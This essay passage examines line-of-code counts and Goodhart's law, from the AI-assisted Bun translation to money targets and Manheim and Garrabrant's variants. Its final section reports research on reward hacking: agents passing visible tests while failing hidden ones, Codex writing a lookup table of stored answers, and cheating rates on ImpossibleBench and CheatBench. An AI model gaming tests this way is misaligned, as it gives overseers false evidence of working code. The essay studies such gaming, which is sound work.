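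A translation finished in May 2026 shows how much the choice matters. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who works for Anthropic and used one of its AI models, ran up to 64 AI agents at once and merged the result after 11 days. The Zig program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, and by July the Rust code had about 780,000. Only the Zig line count was known before the work began, and by that count Sumner translated code faster than Hunt's million lines a month.

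However, all the files had Rust versions long before the job was done. At that stage, Sumner says, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Most of the remaining days went on getting the code to compile and then to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were a much better guide to progress than the line count, though even they missed some of the 19 faults that Sumner says the translation introduced and the team later fixed. A line count also could not measure the benefit to users. The new version fixed 128 bugs, and Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that hardly anyone noticed when Anthropic's own programming tool switched to it in June.

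Bun also creates a problem for defenders of size estimates. Basic COCOMO, which Boehm never meant for a program that large, gives an estimate of about 1,760 person-months for 535 KLOC. Translation is easier than writing something new, and Sumner guessed that three engineers could have done it by hand in about a year, or 36 person-months. The job actually took one engineer less than two weeks, plus about $165,000 worth of AI use at list prices. Rates derived from people typing code don't help in planning work like this.

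Line count might still predict a project's cost. Sumner's AI use comes to about 16 cents for each line in the merged change. GitHub translated the software behind its Copilot programming assistant into Rust in the same year, and Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, puts the cost at about $120,000 for more than 800,000 new lines, or about 15 cents each. Two projects are far too few to establish a rate, and the similarity may be a coincidence, but McConnell's estimators would also start with counts from finished projects.

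The Copilot translation took about 14.5 weeks, much longer than Bun's. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) notes that the team did it in 128 pull requests while still releasing new versions. Even counting the new lines, its pace was about a quarter of Hunt's target. Van Deursen warns that most organisations are not ready to work at either speed. Before they translate anything, they need to untangle their old systems, write thorough tests and find people who understand what the software is supposed to do. That could take years at a tax office or a bank, and a weekly count of translated lines would stay at zero throughout.

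## How well the parable illustrates Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a useful figure, such as a size estimate, once people start using it as a target. The law comes from central banking, where the figure was a country's money supply.

### From money to universities

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the growth of money to control inflation. Each country chose, from several measures of money, the one that had so far followed national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that countries had picked as targets. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure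 on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper theory.

Britain's figures show the sort of thing Goodhart had seen. The authorities changed their approach to money and credit in 1971. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England article, compares the predictions of economists' equations with what happened up to early 1974. Narrow money, roughly cash and current accounts, mostly grew as predicted, but broad money, which includes most other deposits, grew persistently faster. The article attributes this to changes in banks' behaviour under the new arrangements. Banks received no bonus for making broad money grow, so this was not gaming in the way that padding code is.

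The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) was writing about official audits of teaching, research and administration in British universities. These audits are much closer to a line-count target, because the people under inspection knew which figures the inspectors would look at.

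In his later account, Goodhart adds that the authorities may overlook manipulation so that they can claim to have met their target. A manager who has told the board that output is up 60 percent has the same reason not to look closely at the code.

### The example in use

Writers on software often use line counts to illustrate the law. *Software metric outliers* (Cook, 2020), a blog post by a former manager of programmers, says the law predicts that such a measure will produce more lines but not more productivity. Cook expects productivity to fall because programmers will stop reusing code. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a newsletter, lists "lines added" among the terrible metrics that bosses come up with. In management research, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of line counting and cites Strathern before asking whether companies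 are repeating the mistake with AI tokens.

The example is much less common in writing on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Two introductory pages, Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* and AISafety.info's *What is Goodhart's law?*, use it, stating that IBM once paid its programmers per line. Neither gives a source, and Steve Ballmer's complaint about IBM did not concern programmers' pay. Neither page mentions aircraft. The more technical *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates the law with school tests, wind speeds and cobras, and does not mention lines of code.

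### How a bonus can break the link

Line count roughly follows the work that whole projects take, as long as nobody rewards it, which supports using the parable as an example of Goodhart's law. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that explains why a reward might weaken this relationship. In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If the two compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may drill their pupils for the test and neglect everything else. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, even if it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

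Suppose a programmer has ten units of effort to divide between writing lines and improving quality, and the value of the program is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. The manager then offers a bonus for lines:

| Effort on lines and quality | Change in lines | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | none | 25 | none |
| 6 and 4 | +20% | 24 | −4% |
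| 7 and 3 | +40% | 21 | −16% |
| 8 and 2 | +60% | 16 | −36% |

Before the bonus, lines were a good guide to value. If everyone splits their effort evenly, a programmer with six units of effort produces 3 × 3 = 9, and whoever writes more lines also produces more value. After the bonus, a programmer who chases it has 8 units of lines and a value of 16, while an equally hard-working colleague who ignores it has 5 units of lines and a value of 25. The manager, ranking by lines, now places the programmer who produced less value first. This is Goodhart's law as both Goodhart and Strathern put it, because the relationship between lines and value held until the manager used it for control.

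The loss is also small at first. The move from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4 gives the manager a fifth more lines for a 4 percent loss in value, which nobody is likely to notice. If a perfectionist starts at 3 and 7, with a value of 21, a modest bonus that moves the split to 5 and 5 raises the value to 25. A target may therefore improve the work for a while and then damage it, even as the figures continue to rise. Robert Austin described this pattern in his 1996 book, *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, which applied the economists' reasoning to the workplace.

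Austin distinguished measurement meant to motivate people from measurement that only informs managers. A line-count target is the first kind, and a size estimate is the second. A programmer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organisation where AI had raised output from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. The programmer could not say what the extra lines were worth, but compared the count to a canary in a coal mine because a sudden rise should get somebody's attention. Cook used a complexity measure in the same way and found one function a hundred times more complex than anything else the team had written.

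Multiplying quantity by quality gives them equal weight, which suits the argument. The example also assumes that total effort stays at ten units. If the bonus made the programmer work harder, putting 8 units into lines and 4 into quality, the value would rise to 32. Weinberg and Schulman's experiment involved no bonuses, so it can't show how much effort a bonus would shift.

### A measure that was poor already

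Goodhart's and Strathern's versions of the law both concern a measure that works at first and then stops working. The aircraft saying does not fit this pattern, because it treats weight as a bad measure of progress from the start and mentions no reward for adding it.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness in a modern measure, the number of AI tokens a programmer uses. They studied JetBrains, a maker of programming tools that had set no target for token use, and compared the tokens 404 engineers used over five weeks with the commits they made. When the researchers sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits, token use at the 90th percentile of each group was 39 to 240 times what it was at the 10th. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, commits were only about 10 percent higher. Commits are a rough measure too, and they miss the research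 and planning that many JetBrains employees said they used AI for, so those tokens may have been useful in ways the study did not measure. But because JetBrains had set no target, gaming is unlikely to explain all of the measure's weakness. Agarwal and colleagues point out that removing a leaderboard can stop the gaming but will leave the measure as weak as before.

Aircraft weight could illustrate Goodhart's law if the story were different. RAND's estimators found that weight predicted the cost of past aircraft quite well. Suppose an air force read their report and began paying manufacturers by the pound. Designers would then have some reason to leave a bracket heavy, and none to spend a month making it lighter. New aircraft would get heavier with hardly any extra work, so RAND's equations would start to overestimate the work in them. People who add a bonus for weight to the aircraft saying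 are telling this second story.

For lines of code, how well the parable illustrates Goodhart's law depends on what the count is supposed to measure. The count predicts the effort in a whole project tolerably well, and rewarding programmers for it could ruin its accuracy. It was never a good measure of one person's progress in one week, and there a reward could only make it worse. Arbital is careful to say that after IBM's payments the count would have "even less correlation" with productivity than before.

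### Four ways for a measure to fail

By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They divide these effects into four variants, which cover much more than gaming.

*Regressional* failure occurs whenever somebody selects by an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so whoever picks the highest scores tends to pick those inflated by noise. Suppose real work and wordiness contribute equally and independently to the variation in line count. Programmers whose counts are 1,000 lines above average have then done, on average, only 500 lines' worth of extra work. If Twitter's reviewers did rank engineers by lines they had already written, they made this mistake. The distortion between languages that Capers Jones described causes the same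 kind of failure when a manager uses lines per month to choose between teams. This case is especially bad because the error is biased against the better language instead of being random.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which people learned to trust it. A manager in 2020 might reasonably have guessed that a programmer with twice the usual output was unusually productive. In 2026, the same manager might find a programmer with seventeen times the usual output, who probably has a new AI tool. COCOMO's enormous estimate for Bun also came from applying an old relationship to new conditions, but it was a bad forecast rather than an extremal failure, because nobody was selecting programs by length.

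In the *causal* variant, the person in charge changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. AISafety.info compares this to giving basketball players stilts because tall people are good at basketball. A manager who orders everyone to put each brace on its own line increases the number of physical lines without changing what the programs do.

If a programmer adds the same braces to earn a bonus, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the failure *adversarial*, because it involves a second person with different aims. They call this kind of failure the cobra effect, after a supposed case in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Other examples are padding, pasting in routines and leaving dead code in place to raise the count. The same is true when a programmer never pads anything but volunteers for jobs that need a lot of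 routine code and leaves the week-long bug hunts to others.

Several of the best-known stories about line counts, including Atkinson's "-2000", IBM's complaint about Microsoft's negative work and the weekly reports at Aker's airplane company, fit none of the four. In each, the count was misleading or pointless, but nobody used it to choose or reward programmers.

All of these could be seen as potential regressional failures, because a poor measure contains a lot of noise and does damage as soon as anybody uses it to choose. This is a fair defence of people who quote the aircraft saying as a warning, but it extends the law to every imperfect measure. It also doesn't fit aircraft design very well, because extra weight in an aircraft is usually a fault rather than a noisy sign of success.

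### Programmers and AI models

Programmers can protect a manager from a bad target by grumbling, joking about it or handing in a ridiculous number, but a model in training has no comparable way to object. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely, including shortcuts that the people who designed the score would have hated.

For programming, the score usually comes from tests that run the code and check its answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such a score can be. The researchers gave AI agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time and could be run any number of times. The researchers withheld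 a second set that checked the same features in combination. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so they used the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, the usual name for gaming by an AI system.

Scores on the visible tests were close to perfect almost everywhere. Scores on the hidden tests were much lower, and for Anthropic's agent Claude Code the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gap on any program under 10,000 lines was 21 points, and on those over 25,000 lines it was 100. (Zhao and colleagues took these sizes from finished reference programs, so they were using line count as a size estimate, and they called it a coarse one.)

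In one task, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that turns source text into instructions for a processor. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software in charge of the run kept the table because it had the higher visible score, whereas choosing by line count would have kept the genuine compiler.

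Such blatant tricks were rare. More often the agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. For example, one database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, cautions that this pattern is not evidence of hacking by itself. An honest programmer who lacked the skill could produce it too. Zhao and colleagues tried adding visible tests that combined features. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work once the score covered it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. The headline gaps therefore reflect both gaming and inability, and the lookup table is better evidence of gaming than any of the averages.

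The pressure in this experiment came from search, since the software kept high-scoring attempts and nobody retrained the models. On the effect of training, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. A line-count target might affect a programming team in both ways, by affecting who gets promoted and by changing what people do.

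AI models can also decline a bad target, at least when someone gives them a way to. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, but this fell to 9 percent when it could stop and flag the task for a human. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that contradictory tests can lead a model to repair the test and openly report the change, which is roughly what a conscientious programmer might do. However, Zhong and colleagues had told the models not to modify the tests, so even an open repair broke an instruction.

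Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents legitimate tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. In software engineering, where cheating meant looking for an existing fix, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never cheated, while another agent cheated on 68 percent of tasks. Yet GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate averaged 72 percent across all ten kinds of work, so an agent's rate in software engineering is a poor guide to its rate elsewhere. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

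The comparison with programmers holds for the basic mechanism. Managers counted lines because they could not judge all the code, and developers now rely on tests because agents write more than anyone can read. The comparison is less accurate about the goals that compete with the target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the measure. A programmer who gets a bonus for lines still has the old goal, which may include pride in the work and some concern for whoever has to repair it. Training a model on scores helps form its goal in the first place, and any reluctance to cheat has to come from other training or from the instructions. Automated search can also try far more shortcuts than a programmer would have the time or willingness to try.
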